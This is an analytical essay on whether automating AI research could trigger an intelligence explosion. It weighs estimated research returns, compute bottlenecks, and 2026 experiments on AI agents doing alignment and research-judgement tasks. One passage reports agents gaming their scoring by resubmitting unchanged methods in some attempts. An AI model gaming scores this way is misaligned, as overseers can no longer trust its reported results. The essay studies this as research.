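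Progress in efficiency and progress in capability each have a rate of return. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tasks that only humans can do limit how much research people and AI could do together, even if AI labour were unlimited. The capability return is the number of times that limit doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

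If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people still put a ceiling on research. On Tadepalli's preferred assumptions, that ceiling is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises, but research never approaches it because a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that AI could not yet do. These figures give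 a capability return of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency return is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) and is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The time horizon is a strange measure of intelligence because it could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. An infinite horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kind of tasks METR sets, just as infinity on Hutter's rescaled chess measure meant only perfect play.

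Another limitation of Tadepalli's model matters more for Chalmers. If an AI system becomes better than the best human at choosing research directions, the model treats this as a gain in efficiency, as though the system did ordinary work with fewer resources. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by research judgement beyond any human's, which an AI+ might well have.

### Estimated returns to software research

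Most estimates of the efficiency return come from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means the computing needed for the same result fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07.

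Tadepalli compares this with several earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) based theirs on the history of computer chess, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) based theirs on computer vision. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the growth of research inputs with how fast software improved in several fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

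| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

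Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The data also come mostly from periods when people did nearly all the research, so applying the figures to AI researchers assumes that more AI labour would help as much as more human labour did.

Whether the return is 0.83 or 1.2 determines whether growth eventually fades or becomes infinite, but it matters much less over the range that Chalmers needs. Suppose there is no duplicated effort, AI does all the research, and efficiency initially grows at 100% a year. A hundredfold increase then takes about 7.7 years with a return of 0.83 and about 3.2 years with a return of 1.2. A return somewhat below 1 would therefore count against predictions of infinite growth, but not necessarily against Chalmers's thesis, if a hundredfold gain in efficiency is enough for his purposes.

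Cunningham and colleagues come closer to Chalmers's question by asking how much a given increase in one generation's capabilities raises those of the next. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Past progress suggests that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, and doubling research effort is estimated to double efficiency. For progress to accelerate without more people or computers, each 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

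The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower still.

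But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold increase came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If productivity only doubled over those eight points, the recent figure would still be 9%. The calculation is good evidence that the loop could not sustain itself in 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

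### The dispute over computing power

All these calculations become less favourable to an explosion if research needs more computing power as well as more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an explosion in which a growing AI workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. But that workforce also needs computers for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow it down.

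Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A thousand times as many researchers would be of limited use if they had to share the same computers for their experiments.

Nobody knows how well labour can substitute for computing power. The 2025 study found it to be a good substitute in one model and a poor one in another, and Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, though this would be expensive. Tadepalli's 49% figure does not reflect the problem, because the model behind it leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

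Another difficulty is that some improvements in algorithms help much more in training runs that use a lot of computing power than in small ones. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all the others together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

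Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worry with an extreme model in which a system's capability is its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. If both quantities are 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless training compute also rises. If an AI workforce with fixed hardware could make only the gains that don't depend on scale, Tadepalli's efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1.

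That is probably too pessimistic, since laboratories already train at large scale and could keep finding improvements that work there. But it means that past progress, which came with rapidly growing computing power, is a poor guide to what better algorithms could achieve without that growth.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies too, because AI may be able to improve only some of a system's processes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI could cause temporary spurts of growth, which end when the part that AI cannot improve takes up most of the cost.

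These objections are weaker against Chalmers than against the growth models, because he does not assume a fixed supply of computers. More capable AI can earn money to buy more chips. But factories and power stations take years to build, which would lengthen the time between generations. Chalmers would probably treat a shortage of computers as a situational defeater, and the shortage would not settle how much each generation could improve on the last if it had enough computers.

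### Are more capable models better researchers?

The growth models include an assumed relation between a system's ability and its value as a researcher, and experiments in 2026 tested parts of it directly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small language models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem, reading earlier research, inventing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the system rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

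The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and usually still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Fairer evidence of the agents' ability is that starting them from a human idea made no difference to their final performance. It seems they could find good directions by themselves, at least with the research literature to draw on.

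Chen and colleagues also had a model work on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, tried to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on tests of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

The experiments show that current models can do a useful part of AI design when they have a score to improve. Sonnet 5's work on the stronger model is not a step in Chalmers's series, however, because people had already built that model and Sonnet 5 made it better behaved without making it more intelligent. The experiments also don't compare weaker and stronger models as researchers on the same problem, so they cannot show how quickly research ability rises with general ability.

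Many research questions have no score for judging the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people find results hard to judge, automated research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Over many generations, such errors could leave designers confident in a system that does not work as they think.

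Choosing what to work on is one of these tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They kept 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences, and estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Two models that were among the best at general tasks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance.

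If research ability simply followed general ability, these two should have been among the best at judging proposals too. The results therefore give some support to Aleksander's doubt that intelligence and design skill go together, but only weakly, because with so few pairs each score could easily be off by ten percentage points. The experts also found the task hard, and agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

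The test is also a flawed measure of design capacity because it rewards agreement with human researchers, so a model that judged proposals better than they do would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a partial check. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the models' ideas lower marks, especially for their chance of success. They marked down ideas that no human paper shared most heavily, which suggests that the models' unusual ideas were mostly just weaker.

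Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic study of decisions in AI research that points the other way. Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the study compares successive models, which any test of the proportionality thesis must do. A thorough test would also have to measure how good a successor each model can build.

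### Do the improvements still come from people?

Some sceptics think there is no self-improvement loop to measure. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement by an AI system. In his account, every experiment produced modest gains for one or two cycles before levelling off. He also wrote that people made every major advance in design and chose the goals, the data and the amount of computing power.

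His claim about one or two cycles was already too strong. Earlier that year, Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting coding agent had improved over 80 rounds. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments also kept finding better methods over many attempts, and did not need people to choose their direction. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that AI can help find ideas that experts had missed for decades, although mathematics is not AI design.

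The agents still depended on people to control the goal and the scoring. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose the failures, the tests, the models and the rules, and without a test the agents would have had nothing to improve. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance.

El Louadi also argues that progress is getting more expensive. He reports that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU is a poor choice of test, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

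Successive improvements do take more and more research effort, and the growth models already include this. It is why β is above zero and why estimates of returns divide by the growth of research effort. An explosion is still possible in these models because better AI would supply more of that effort.

El Louadi was probably right about the state of the loop in 2025. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that progress over that period would not have kept accelerating without more people and computers. But AI then did only a small part of the research, so the absence of an explosion is little evidence of what would happen if AI did most of it. AI's share of the research is rising quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the fraction of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.
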